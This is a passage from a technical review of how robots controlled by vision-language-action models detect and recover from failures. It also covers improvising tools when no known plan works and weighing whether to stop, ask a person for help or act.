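Here μ(t) is the average score at that moment among successful attempts that the researchers set aside for calibration, and h(t) is a safety margin. In one version, the score is a running total that can only rise, even during a successful attempt, so the threshold has to change over time. The researchers choose h so that at most a share α of new successful attempts, such as 5 percent when α = 0.05, should ever cross the threshold and cause a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover the share of failures that the detector catches.

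The researchers compared the methods by the probability that a detector would score a random failure above a random success, which is 50 percent for guessing. On simulated tasks that the detectors had trained on, SAFE reached 82 percent and the best novelty measure reached 81. On tasks held back from training, SAFE reached 78 percent and the best novelty measure 74. Learning from failures helped mainly with new tasks, where the gain was still only four percentage points.

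The false-alarm guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, built a SAFE-style detector with a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but the rate averaged 26.5 percent on new attempts. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, improved detection by also training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes and instructions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents a detector that also identifies the likely type of failure and adds less than 1 percent to the computation. Its guarantees also weaken as conditions move away from those of calibration, so guarantees of this kind are least reliable in unanticipated situations.

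The fourth approach shows a recording to a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures and text, and asks whether the task succeeded. *RoboJev* (2026) gives its model the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames and the last image from any other cameras. It converts the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" into a probability of success. It judges only finished attempts, so it can prompt a retry but can't stop a bad movement halfway.

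*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. The judges did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depended on whether parts had really made contact, none scored above 0.60, and guessing would score 0.50. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures mostly did worse than general-purpose ones. Cropping the video to the relevant part raised the best judge's score by about two percentage points.

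When the evidence was ambiguous, the judges tended to label an attempt a success, which is the more harmful error. Their weakness at judging contact also suggests that robots should not rely on cameras alone to detect failures. A force sensor measures contact directly. Four of the FailBench sources had recorded force or sound, but the judges received only images and text. FoRe's one-line check may well detect a missed grasp more reliably than a large model analyzing video.

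### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. In *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, Landeg and Tambe (2026) tested a detector on 2,772 simulated attempts, 135 of which failed. It flagged 80 percent of the failures and 2 percent of the successes. That makes about 108 true alarms and 53 false ones, so about a third of the alarms were false.

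Now suppose that the robot improves while the detector stays the same. Let p be the share of tasks that fail, d the share of failures that the detector flags, and f the share of successes that it flags. Then

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p)f / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The table applies d = 0.80 and f = 0.02 to 10,000 tasks.

| Tasks that fail | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
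|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 400 | 190 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 80 | 198 | 71% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 200 | 96% |

A home robot that did ten tasks a day and failed at one task in 1,000 would give a false alarm about every five days and a true one about every four months. A carer might well stop responding before the first true alarm. A more sensitive setting makes false alarms more frequent. When Landeg and Tambe lowered the threshold, the detector caught 96 percent of failures but flagged 6.1 percent of successes. At those rates, most of the alarms would be false even in their own data.

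Detectors look much better in tests where robots fail often. *OGAM* (2026) monitors which objects a VLA's attention falls on. It reworded ten instructions that OpenVLA had always carried out correctly, and OpenVLA then failed 67 of 130 attempts. The monitor stopped 58 of the failures and 3 of the 63 successes. That means 95 percent of its alarms were correct, even though its false-alarm rate was more than twice the one in the table.

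How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a robot that stops, resets and starts again. The highest false-alarm rate at which this is better than never stopping is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T − t) / (Δ + C)

A failed attempt lasts T time steps, each of which costs c, and the alarm sounds at time t. Stopping early therefore saves an average of d c (T − t) per failure. Δ is the cost of a needless reset minus the cost of the time the abandoned attempt would still have taken. C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start. All costs are measured in units of one reset.

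In one test, 13.7 percent of attempts failed, each after 220 steps. A simple detector, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped moving for too long, caught 88 percent of the failures, at step 133 on average. With c = 0.00103, Δ = 0.944 and C = 0.297, the formula gives a limit of 1.01 percent on the false-alarm rate. The detector's actual rate was 7.25 percent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even for a detector that flagged every failure at the start, the limit would be only 2 to 3.3 percent.

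These figures come from simulation, where a failure only wastes time. If a failure could injure someone, catching it would matter far more, and many more false alarms would be acceptable. The same study found a flaw in how researchers often score detectors. Every failed attempt ran until time was up, so a detector that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly.

### Why a VLA rarely recovers by itself

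Engineers train most VLAs on recordings of people steering robots through tasks, and mainly keep recordings of successful attempts. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) explains why this makes the models brittle. A small error puts the arm somewhere that the recordings barely cover. The VLA's next movement is less reliable there, so it tends to take the arm even further from what the recordings cover. Demonstrations without mistakes also contain no examples of how to correct them.

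Correcting errors can make a robot much more likely to complete a long task, even if its movements are no more accurate. Suppose a task takes 500 movements, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error, and any uncorrected error makes the task fail. If the robot corrects no errors, its chance of success is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. If it can correct four errors out of five, that rises to about 90 percent.

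Giving a robot more time does little to help. Landeg and Tambe doubled the time limit on a set of long simulated tasks, and success rose by only 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points across three VLAs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues examined 66 failed attempts by restarting the simulation from many points in each. Only 14 had any point from which the VLA, continuing on its own, had at least an even chance of success. A fixed routine of pausing, letting go and backing away raised this number to 33. But the median step for the last such point was 64, long before the simple detector's average alarm. With a weaker version of the VLA, the same routine made recovery less likely.

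Zheng and colleagues let a vision-language-action model (VLA) run until it fails, then train a second action generator on the failed attempts. When the robot chooses its next movement, the software steers it away from what the second generator would do. The method is meant to prevent errors as well as correct them, and no one has to list the possible errors first.

### Retrying and backtracking

The obvious way to recover from a failed grasp is to try again. FoRe trains a separate retry policy, a model that controls the robot only during retries. In training, a simulated arm starts in the position it would reach after a missed grasp, and an attempt earns a reward if the object stays in the grip during a test lift. On 22 simulated tasks with a suction gripper, with 50 attempts at each, success rose from 69.2 to 87.6 percent for one vision-language-action (VLA) model and from 85.9 to 92.4 percent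 for another. On real robots, the gains were 25.0 and 21.7 percentage points.

A better grasp doesn't help if the robot is reaching for the wrong thing. *Body and Soul* (2026) found that VLAs chose the wrong target in 24 percent of failures and lost track of the order of steps or their progress in another 19 percent.

Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, uses a controller that replays the arm's recent movements in reverse when the predicted chance of failure passes a threshold, then hands control back to the unchanged VLA. If those movements included a grasp, the gripper reopens. Like spacecraft safe mode, Backtrack does not need to find the cause of the problem. But it returns only the arm to an earlier position, so a fallen mug stays where it fell. The arm may also knock something else on its way back.

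The researchers tested the method on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, with 2,500 attempts per VLA on the ten longest tasks. The method cut failures by 19 to 48 percent, but the researchers had chosen its settings partly on the same tasks. In the test runs not used to choose them, the gain for the strongest VLA, π0.5, was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6, while the gains for the other two hardly changed.

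The gain also depends on how often the robot fails without help. If S and F are the shares of attempts that would succeed and fail without help, and the method rescues a fraction c of failures but spoils a fraction b of successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS. On one set of easy tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure, so spoiling 1 percent of successes would lose more than rescuing every failure would gain. Two of the three VLAs did slightly worse on those tasks with backtracking. A more sensitive setting reduced π0.5's success on the long tasks by 1.9 points.

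*Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery method that gives the robot a familiar goal instead of returning it to a familiar position. The method needs a vision-language-action model that generates a picture of the next stage before it acts. Before the task starts, the software stores up to 12 such pictures. After an error, it selects one as the goal, because a new picture based on the disturbed scene might be unreliable. In 480 simulated attempts with one deliberate disturbance each, success rose from 56.3 to 74.0 percent when the software was given the time of the disturbance. When it had to detect the disturbance itself, success rose to 64.4 percent, less than half the gain.

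*Body and Soul*, by contrast, concludes that recovery is the bottleneck, and cites a study that predicted failures early but found that none of four responses reliably helped. The two results are compatible, because a robot needs both a timely alarm and a recovery that works from that point.

### Recova and F4R

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to covering the whole process of noticing a failure, recovering and starting again. It uses one policy for the task and another for recoveries, which follows instructions such as "push the stuck ring down". A vision-language model monitors the camera images to determine when intervention is needed. If the robot has stalled without disturbing anything, a person demonstrates the task. If the scene is disturbed and the recovery policy has learned a suitable response, the robot tries it. If there is no such response, or it fails,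 a person demonstrates the recovery. The vision-language model then compares the scene with the initial images to check that the robot can start again.

Each demonstration is added to the training data, giving the robot more examples of recovery to learn from. This is a form of DAgger, a method in which people provide corrections for the situations a robot gets into. These corrections show how to recover from mistakes, which recordings of flawless performance don't. An AI agent also rebuilds the workplace in simulation and practises recoveries there without the risk of breaking anything.

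The real-world tests used two-armed robots. Additional training of the task policy raised average success from 23.8 to 77.5 percent, and switching on the recovery skills raised it to 87.5 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional training, which made failures less frequent. The increase from the recovery skills, from 62 to 70 successes in 80 trials, could be due to chance. On one task, people took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth, a striking drop but one based on few attempts.

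*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses failures to retrain the robot between deployments instead of rescuing the attempt in progress. An AI agent studies video of a failure and identifies the stage at which it happened and the cause. The system then rebuilds the scene in simulation, varies the conditions that seem to have caused the failure, and trains the VLA on the results. The agent's diagnosis matched a person's in 69 of 80 cases on the first attempt and in 74 after a second. The remaining six cases involved small shifts in camera angle or changes in lighting, which are hard to distinguish from real events in the scene.

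With about an hour of preparation for each method, F4R did better than collecting more human demonstrations of the failed situations or training in simulations that varied everything broadly. This suggests that diagnosing the failure was worth the effort.

| | Robot and tasks | Trials | Success without the method | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recova (Liu and colleagues) | Two-armed YAM robots: packing a pencil box, stacking rings, drawing and discarding mahjong tiles | 20 per task and version | 23.8% originally; 77.5% with additional training only | 87.5% |
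| F4R (Yu and colleagues) | UR5 arm: picking fruit, placing a cup, stacking bowls, putting a block in a drawer | 20 per task and setting | 26.25% originally; 71.25% with more demonstrations; 77.5% with broad simulation | 90% |
| Backtrack (Landeg and Tambe) | Simulated arm: ten long tabletop tasks | 2,500 per VLA | SmolVLA 61.0%; π0-FAST 85.3%; π0.5 94.7% | 68.4%; 92.4%; 96.3% |

The F4R row gives results under the conditions that had caused failures. Under the original conditions, the success rate rose from 62.5 to 93.75 percent. The tasks and starting points differ too much for the rows to be ranked.

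### How new is "out of distribution"?

Many of these papers test robots "out of distribution", meaning under conditions the training data did not cover. Such conditions could include a truly unanticipated situation, but the researchers tested much smaller changes.

| Work | What was new in the test |
|---|---|
| SAFE | In one benchmark, three of its ten tasks |
| VLA-Scope | Seven categories of change, defined in advance |
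| SAFECAST | Clutter, lighting, objects, starting positions or wording |
| Recova, in simulation | Objects that had swapped places, or a different target object |
| F4R | Layout, lighting, background or distracting objects |
| *Back to the Familiar Future* | A shifted gripper, or an object moved or laid on its side |

Most of these are known variables with unfamiliar values, more like unusually large disturbances than gaps in the robot's model. They are still worth testing because current VLAs fail on them surprisingly often. When Yu and colleagues turned the drawer to a new angle, the original VLA never closed it. After F4R's training, the robot completed that task in 85 percent of trials. But it had trained on reconstructions of the same kind of failure, so its designers had by then prepared it for the situation.

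Some tests also leave out the hardest cases. Shin and colleagues excluded physical damage, impossible instructions and objects that left the workspace. Landeg and Tambe's test comes a little closer to real surprises because nobody scripted their VLAs' errors, but the tasks and objects were familiar and nothing could break.

The lamp cord caught around the pitcher would be a much harder test. A novelty detector might not react, because lamps and pitchers are both familiar. FoRe's check would find that the gripper was holding the lamp firmly. If the pitcher fell and smashed, moving the arm back would not repair it. Recova might do better, since its vision-language model can propose a recovery that it has not yet stored. But a person would have to demonstrate that recovery the first time, and a robot deep in rubble with no radio link has nobody to demonstrate it.

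## Can a robot improvise when none of its known plans works?

Recovery methods mostly return a robot to a plan it already has. That doesn't help when the plan could never have worked because a tool is missing or the robot doesn't know the necessary action. Sarathy and Scheutz call this a MacGyver problem, after the 1980s television agent who escaped danger using everyday objects. Their definition helps show what a robot has to learn to improvise, and how much of that recent robots have learned for themselves.

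### Plans and MacGyver problems

Classical planning describes the world with a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition function γ, which gives the state that each action leads to. A state is a list of facts, such as "the robot is holding the pliers". An action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. A planning problem adds a starting state s₀ and a goal g, which is a set of facts that the robot has to make true. A plan π is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if

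g ⊆ γ(s₀, π)

In words, the final state must contain every fact in the goal.

Sarathy and Scheutz apply this description to both the robot's world, W, and its subdomain, Σ. W contains everything that a robot with its sensors and motors could perceive and do, while Σ contains only the part the robot currently knows about. In a MacGyver problem, some sequence of actions in W reaches the goal, but no sequence in Σ does.

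Whether something is a MacGyver problem therefore depends on the robot. Sarathy and Scheutz (2018), in *MacGyver Problems*, note that nobody would expect a Roomba vacuum cleaner to pick up a block, since it has no arms. No new knowledge would let it do so.

### The missing screwdriver

In the 2017 paper's main example, a robot has to tighten a screw that sits loosely in two blocks. It has a toolbox with a screwdriver, pliers and a hammer, and a towel, a coin, a mug and some duct tape are nearby. Normally the robot would select the screwdriver, engage the screw and install it, but the screwdriver is missing. The table follows the example to its end, and some of the facts in the last column are filled in from the story.

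| Step | What the robot tries | What happens | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | select(screwdriver, screw) | The action is impossible | isAvailable(screwdriver) is false |
| 2 | Its other tools | The hammer is for nails and the pliers are for gripping | No known plan tightens the screw |
| 3 | reachAndEngage(coin, screw) | The coin fits the slot | A new action: engaging a screw with an object that is not a tool |
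| 4 | The same action on a recessed screw | The coin is too short | isReachable(coin, screw) is false |
| 5 | grab(pliers, coin) | The pliers hold the coin | A new action: gripping an object that is not a fastener |
| 6 | install(screw, pliers with coin) | The screw tightens | The pliers and coin together work as a screwdriver |

The robot's original actions accept only tools and fasteners. To get the new actions in steps 3 and 5, it has to loosen this rule and try the original actions with other objects.

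Loosening rules makes the search much larger. If the two blocks count as one pair, the example's eight kinds of fact give 31 facts about the tools and fasteners. These can combine in 2³¹ ways, or about two billion. Treating the towel, coin, mug and tape as possible tools raises the total to 67 facts and more than 10²⁰ combinations. Most of these combinations could never occur, but the robot has no quick way to tell which ones matter.

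The example also shows that a robot's options depend heavily on how someone encodes its knowledge. Under the printed rules, a robot holding any gripping tool can use it to grab a screw and then install it. A robot that managed to pick up the pliers would therefore not need the coin. Sarathy and Scheutz note that they left out part of the domain for lack of space, and the missing part may rule out this solution.

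### Errors in the definition and the proof

Let R(W) be the states that the robot could reach in its world, and R(Σ) the states it can reach with its current knowledge. The formal definition, as printed, requires that

g ⊆ s′ for every state s′ that is in R(W) but not in R(Σ)

Read literally, this requires every newly reachable state to satisfy the goal. The screwdriver example would fail that test, because the robot could also reach a new state in which it holds the coin in the pliers but the screw is still loose. If there were no newly reachable states, any goal would pass.

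The word should clearly be "some". The 2018 version has the same condition, but its diagram marks five unreachable states as possible goals of different MacGyver problems, which makes sense only if one suitable state is enough. Even with "some", the definition would include the screw problem when the screwdriver is back in its box and the usual plan works, because tightening the screw with a coin would still lead to a new state that satisfies the goal. A complete definition must require both that at least one state in R(W) satisfies the goal and that no state in R(Σ) does.

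The paper's first theorem is that a computer can always decide whether something is a MacGyver problem, because the number of states is finite and it can search them all. The second is that this question is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description. Ordinary planning, in its unrestricted form, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

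The proof that recognising MacGyver problems is this hard contains a slip. It takes any planning problem, treats it as everything the robot knows, and builds a larger world in which an extra action leads from every state to the goal. According to the proof, the original problem has a solution exactly when the new one is a MacGyver problem. But the goal is always reachable in the larger world, so the new problem is a MacGyver problem exactly when the original has no solution.

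The theorem still holds after the correction. The construction actually shows that recognising MacGyver problems is at least as hard as recognising unsolvable planning problems. A program that decides whether a plan exists can also decide whether none exists by swapping "yes" and "no", which takes no more memory. The same swap works for every problem in EXPSPACE, so the class is closed under complement. Recognising unsolvable planning problems is therefore also EXPSPACE-complete, which makes recognising MacGyver problems EXPSPACE-hard.

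A robot therefore usually can't be sure it is stuck. If it has searched for ten minutes without finding a plan, there may be no plan, or it may need another minute. The theorem concerns the worst case, and many everyday problems are much easier. But the decision procedure also needs a full description of W, which the robot by definition doesn't have. In practice, the robot needs rules of thumb for when to stop planning and start experimenting.

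### Why nobody can compute the M-number

The 2017 paper proposes measuring a MacGyver problem's difficulty by its M-number:

M = K(Ω)

Here Ω is the set of best strategies for solving the problem, including the discoveries each one requires. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text and stops.

No program can compute K for every text. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all possible texts in order, find the first whose shortest program is more than a million bits long, and print it. But the second program would need far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Compression software can give an upper limit on K, but somebody would first have to know the best strategies.

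Even a computable M-number might not measure how hard these problems are. "Hold the coin in the pliers and turn" is a short instruction, but a robot might take a very long time to think of it. The 2018 version leaves out the M-number and suggests other measures, such as the number of dead ends, the number of changes to the robot's knowledge, and whether the robot can use what it learned on another problem.

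That version also lists five abilities a robot needs: detecting that it is stuck, restructuring the problem, experimenting, noticing when something unexpected happens, and adding the discovery to its knowledge. In its example, a robot has to move a block without touching it. The robot turns a cup upside down over the block and notices that the block has disappeared from view. It works out that the cup encloses the block, then slides both across the table. Sarathy and Scheutz wrote at the time that nobody had found a general solution to such problems.

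### Building and replacing tools

The first robots to improvise tools did so within narrow limits. *Tool Macgyvering* (Nair, Balloch and Chernova, 2019) sorts this kind of improvisation into three levels, using the example of joining two boards when the screwdriver is missing.

| Level | What differs from the usual method | With an existing object | With a constructed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The object | Turn the screw with a knife | Turn it with a coin in a clothespin |
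| 2 | The object and the action | Hit the screw with a hammer | Hit it with a stick joined to a rock |
| 3 | The object, the action and the effect | Tie the boards with a rope | Knit a rope from yarn and tie them |

Their robot arm worked at level 1. It received a 3D model of a hammer, spoon or spatula and four loose parts. It ranked pairs of parts by how closely their shapes, sizes and proportions matched the model, then built and tested the best-ranked pair. The first hammer fell apart when it hit a box, so the robot built another. The first spatula failed because the magnets that should have joined its parts repelled each other. When the robot knew where the magnets were, it needed 2 attempts for the hammer, 1 for the spoon and 2 for the spatula. Without that information, it needed 6, 14 and 17. The researchers also supplied the motion for using each tool and assumed that the robot could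 see whether the tool had worked.

A year later, the group extended the method to consider materials. In *Tool Macgyvering*, Nair, Shrivatsav and Chernova (2020) scored each pair of objects on shape, material and how well the two could be joined, then added the three scores. A handheld spectrometer identified materials from reflected light, which kept the robot from using unsuitable ones, such as foam for a hammer. With 58 objects new to the system, the full score ranked a correct combination in the top five 67 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a random order. The robot built working tools with 96.67 percent accuracy. When it also had to choose between building a tool and using a single object, it chose correctly 83.33 percent of the time.

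One way this system joins objects is by holding one in another, and the paper's example is a coin held in pliers. That was also the solution to the screwdriver problem, which counted as a MacGyver problem in 2017 because solving it required discovering that pliers can grip other objects. Here, the researchers gave the system that knowledge in advance.

The 2019 system started from a model of the tool it had to replace, and the 2020 system from a named action, such as "hit" or "scoop". Nair and Chernova (2020), in *Feature Guided Search for Creative Problem Solving Through Tool Construction*, started from a whole task. Their planner explores first the state s with the lowest value of

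f(s) = g(s) + h(s) − φ(s)

In this formula, g(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is the estimated remaining cost, and φ(s) is the score of the objects the robot would use. The planner therefore tries promising combinations of objects early, which cut the search effort by about 93 percent compared with standard methods. If it finds nothing, it searches again without the material and attachment readings, in case a wrong reading ruled out a good combination.

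This planner can also change the method to suit the available objects. If a robot has to hang a picture and can't build a good hammer, it might build a screwdriver and use a screw instead of a nail. This falls short of level 3 because the researchers had already written the hammering, tightening and joining actions into the planner, so the robot was choosing between methods that people had given it.

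By 2022, researchers had begun to treat such work as part of a field called creative problem solving, which combines planning and learning with the study of creativity in computers. One framework from that year describes a system by how it formulates the problem, represents its knowledge, changes that knowledge and evaluates the result. For the early tool-building robots, people did most of the work of formulating the problem and representing the knowledge, and the robots searched through combinations and tested them.

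### Ideas from language models

Language models removed the need to list every object's possible uses by hand. But when *MacGyver* (2023) tested models on more than 1,600 written problems that called for unusual uses of objects, they often proposed physically impossible steps. They did better when prompted to check whether each step was feasible, or to consider many uses for each object before choosing a solution. Those models are now far out of date, but it still matters whether a plausible idea is feasible.

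*VLMgineer* (2025) uses a vision-language model to design a new tool and the motion for using it. For comparison, people had five minutes to describe a tool and a motion in English, and the model turned each description into five designs with ten candidate motions each. The method is closer to engineering than to improvisation, since a robot in rubble would still have to make the tool.

Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, use a physics simulation to check a language model's suggestions. The robot already knows how to do a task with its usual tool, such as pulling a puck with a toy hockey stick. GPT-5.2 suggests features of the stick that might matter, such as its length or blade angle. The system changes these one at a time in simulation to find the range of each within which the stick still works. It then reshapes the virtual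 stick to match each nearby object. If the reshaped stick's features fall within those ranges, the robot tries that object.

The researchers ran three tasks ten times each. A robot arm had to pull in the puck with something like a cane or a selfie stick, and scoop candy with something like a spatula or a toy shoe. A four-legged Spot robot had to choose something to stand on, such as a milk crate, to reach a high shelf. Each method got as many guesses as there were suitable objects, and its score shows how many of those objects it identified.

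| Task | GPT-5.2 alone | With simulated experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling | 20% | 90% |
| Scooping | 0% | 40% |
| Reaching | 0% | 66.7% |

The image-based methods often favoured objects that looked right but were physically unsuitable, such as a crowbar too heavy for the arm. GPT-5.2 is no longer among the strongest models, so the gap may be smaller today. The method also measures weight directly by having the arm lift the object and stop if it is too heavy. It did not account for the toy shoe bending or a metal spoon's unexpected balance, and the researchers attributed two wrong classifications out of 24 to these differences between simulation and reality.

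### World Action Planner

*World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) uses a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after an action. A vision-language model proposes simple actions based on the scene, such as moving to a point or closing the gripper, and the world model generates a short video of the likely result. If the video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the path. The system then compares videos for several nearby positions and uses the most promising one.

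The researchers compared the system with the same planner without a world model, and with π0.5, the VLA from the recovery experiments.

| Test | Trials | π0.5 | Planner without world model | World Action Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks in new sequences, simulated | 250 | 9.6% | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Familiar tasks with objects moved, simulated | 300 | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82.0% |
| New tasks, simulated | 100 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 78.0% |
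| New tasks, real robot arm | 40 | 0% | 10.0% | 65.0% |

In the real-robot test, the arm had to put a green or purple can into a white basket, and it succeeded in 26 of 40 trials instead of 4. Nobody had demonstrated the task, but the researchers supplied the gripping and releasing routines, the low-level controller and the stages of the planning process. They also trained the world model on ten failed attempts to place the green can.

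Learning from failures is an advantage because a failed attempt can still show a robot how cans and baskets behave, which is useful for any task that involves them, whereas a demonstration teaches it one task. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified setting with a finite number of states. With a fixed amount of training data, a robot that imitates experts can perform worse on average as the number of tasks grows. For a robot that learns a shared model of the world, the error limit does not depend on the number of tasks, provided the robot can tell when each task has succeeded.

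However, the films are only as accurate as the world model. If the model's training had never included a cord pulling on something, its film might show the lamp moving safely away while the pitcher stayed on the table. The planner would then approve the movement that breaks the pitcher.

### Thea

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design of AI coding agents to robots. A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it tools, memory and feedback. In the paper's harness, called Thea, a language model chooses one tool at a time, such as "pick up" or "open drawer", and receives the result before choosing the next. Thea keeps a running list of known objects and their positions. After each attempt to handle an object, a separate model judges from camera images whether the attempt worked and, if not, why.

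The main tests used a wheeled robot with two arms, with 20 trials of putting one object into a basket, 20 of clearing a whole table and 15 of carrying an object between two tables. Thea had the highest success rate on all three tasks, and its lead grew as the tasks became longer. Two of the rival systems had the same tools, so their results differed because of how they chose tools and responded to failures.

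Wang and colleagues explain the advantage with a formula. If one attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, the judge is right with probability α, and the robot may try up to k times, the chance of completing the step is

p* = pα(1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r), where r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α

Here r is the chance that the judge reports a failure, rightly or wrongly. With p = 0.8, α = 0.93 and k = 5, a five-step task succeeds 91 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent without checks and retries. But if p = 0, then p* = 0 however often the robot tries. In a MacGyver problem, every known plan has at least one step with p = 0, so the robot needs a different step.

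Thea can sometimes work out a new plan by combining its tools. In one demonstration, a user asked for a power bank that was not on the list of known objects. Without a script for the search, the robot opened the upper drawer of a cabinet, found nothing, closed it, and then found the power bank in the lower drawer. In another, the user wanted water but there was none, so the robot asked which of the other drinks to bring instead of choosing one itself.

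People supplied the tools. The language model could call 13 on the wheeled robot, including separate ones for opening and closing drawers. In one demonstration, a humanoid robot packed snacks into a basket, picked it up and handed it over by calling tools named "pack_snacks", "lift_basket" and "hand_over". The language model put the tools in order, but most of the skill was in the tools.

### Improvisation or recombination?

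Sarathy and Scheutz's definition is too broad to separate these results. It lets a robot extend its knowledge by making an observation or taking advice, so looking in a drawer for a power bank could count as solving a MacGyver problem. A stricter definition of improvisation requires a new use of an object or action. The judgements in the last column of the table use this stricter definition.

| Work | Evidence | What people supplied | Judgement |
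|---|---|---|---|
| Nair and colleagues, 2019 | Three tools, each built under two conditions | Model of the tool, magnets, motions | Improvised objects, level 1 |
| Nair and colleagues, 2020 | Six kinds of tool, from a set of 58 objects | Motions, suitable materials, which tools can grip or pierce | Improvised objects, level 1 |
| Nair and Chernova | Six kinds of tool in three kinds of task | All the actions, including joining | Level 1, plus a choice between known methods |
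| Akbulut and colleagues | Three tasks, ten runs each | The skill with the usual tool | Improvised objects, level 1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 650 simulated and 40 real trials | Gripping, releasing and the controller | New movements, but ordinary uses of objects |
| Wang and colleagues | 55 trials and several demonstrations | All the tools | Recombination of supplied skills |

A useful way to judge the level 1 results is by how much the designers had to foresee. In 2020, they had to list suitable materials for each action. By 2026, a robot could get the relevant features from a language model and test them in a simulator, so the designers had to foresee much less. A sceptic could object that even this is not improvisation, because a robot with a program for finding substitutes has a known plan for missing tools. But by that standard no program could ever improvise, and people also use general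 methods when they improvise.

Recombination can be just as useful as a more creative solution, for example to someone who needs a power bank. But it is limited to what the supplied tools allow, and none of these robots discovered a level 2 or level 3 solution that people had not already written into it. The repair of Curiosity's drill was at level 2 because engineers achieved the same effect by pushing with the whole arm. These experiments did not give robots a problem of that kind, so they don't show whether current systems could solve one.

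### Having the idea and carrying it out

A robot's success in finding a solution is weak evidence that it can carry it out. Akbulut and colleagues' main scores, for example, measure how well the robot chose suitable objects, not how often it completed a task from start to finish. The 2019 robot's first hammer broke on impact, although it was the best match in theory.

World Action Planner gives the clearest measure of the gap between identifying what to do and physically doing it. The same vision-language model planned the same tasks for the same arm, with and without a world model that let it preview its movements. Without the preview, it correctly identified that the can belonged in the basket but succeeded in only 10 percent of real trials. It did better with the preview. Wang and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which leading AI models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's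 joints directly but did well when they supervised controllers trained for the job.

Today's language models can probably generate the idea of using the coin within seconds. It is hard for a robot hand to pick up a coin with pliers, keep it straight in the slot and turn it without slipping, and none of these experiments tested that. A person can suggest the coin by radio, as engineers did with the new way of drilling on Mars, but the robot still needs the skill to use it.

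## When should a robot stop, ask for help or carry on?

A robot that has found a possible use for a coin must still decide whether to try it, stop, or hand the problem to a person. Stopping can do harm, even though it seems cautious.

### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose something has surprised a robot and it has one untested idea. If it stops, it gives up the task and waits until someone finds it in the normal course of things. If it asks for help, it waits for a person who may or may not solve the problem. If it acts, the idea works or fails. The expected losses are roughly

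Stop: V + rT

Ask: k + rt + (1 − h)B

Act: (1 − q)D

V is the loss from giving up the task, and r is the expected harm from each minute of waiting. T is the wait if the robot calls nobody, and t is the wait until a person it has called can help. The loss from taking up that person's attention is k. The person succeeds with probability h, and the loss if they fail is B. The robot's own idea works with probability q, and the loss if it fails is D. The best response is the one with the smallest total expected loss.

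Setting the losses from asking and acting equal gives the longest wait for help that is worth accepting:

t* = [(1 − q)D − k − (1 − h)B] / r

The table applies this to three cases. A rover has stopped on a slope where its wheels were slipping, and its engineers need a day to respond. A snake robot is wedged in rubble, but its cable still works and the crew can help within five minutes. A care robot has half lifted a woman out of bed when the sling shifts, and the nearest carer is ten minutes away. The numbers are invented, and the points can't be compared across columns.

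| | Parked rover | Wedged snake robot | Person half lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 + 0.001 × 1,440 = 6.4 | 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52 | 2 + 3 × 20 = 62 |
| Ask | 1 + 0.001 × 1,440 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 | 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.25 × 40 = 13 | 1 + 3 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 36 |
| Act | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.5 × 60 = 30 | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Longest worthwhile wait, t* | 12.5 days | 90 minutes | 3 minutes |

The rover should ask for help, even if it has to wait well over a week for an answer. The snake robot should also ask, but if its cable broke it couldn't, and trying to wriggle free would then be better than stopping. If wriggling might bring rubble down on a survivor, the robot should stay where it is once D exceeds 104.

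For the woman in the sling, stopping is the worst of the three options. She may be in pain or slipping further, so each minute carries a large penalty. If a carer in the room could help within 30 seconds, the penalty for asking would be only 7.5 points. If the carer is ten minutes away, the robot should try to lower her, and it can call the carer while it does so.

That answer depends heavily on q. If the chance of lowering her safely were below 64 percent instead of 85, waiting for the carer would be better. But q is the number that a robot is least likely to estimate accurately when something unexpected happens. Designers can avoid some of this guesswork by preparing a way to lower a person from any point in the lift. If that method worked 99 percent of the time, the expected loss would be one point, far less than for any of the three responses in the table.

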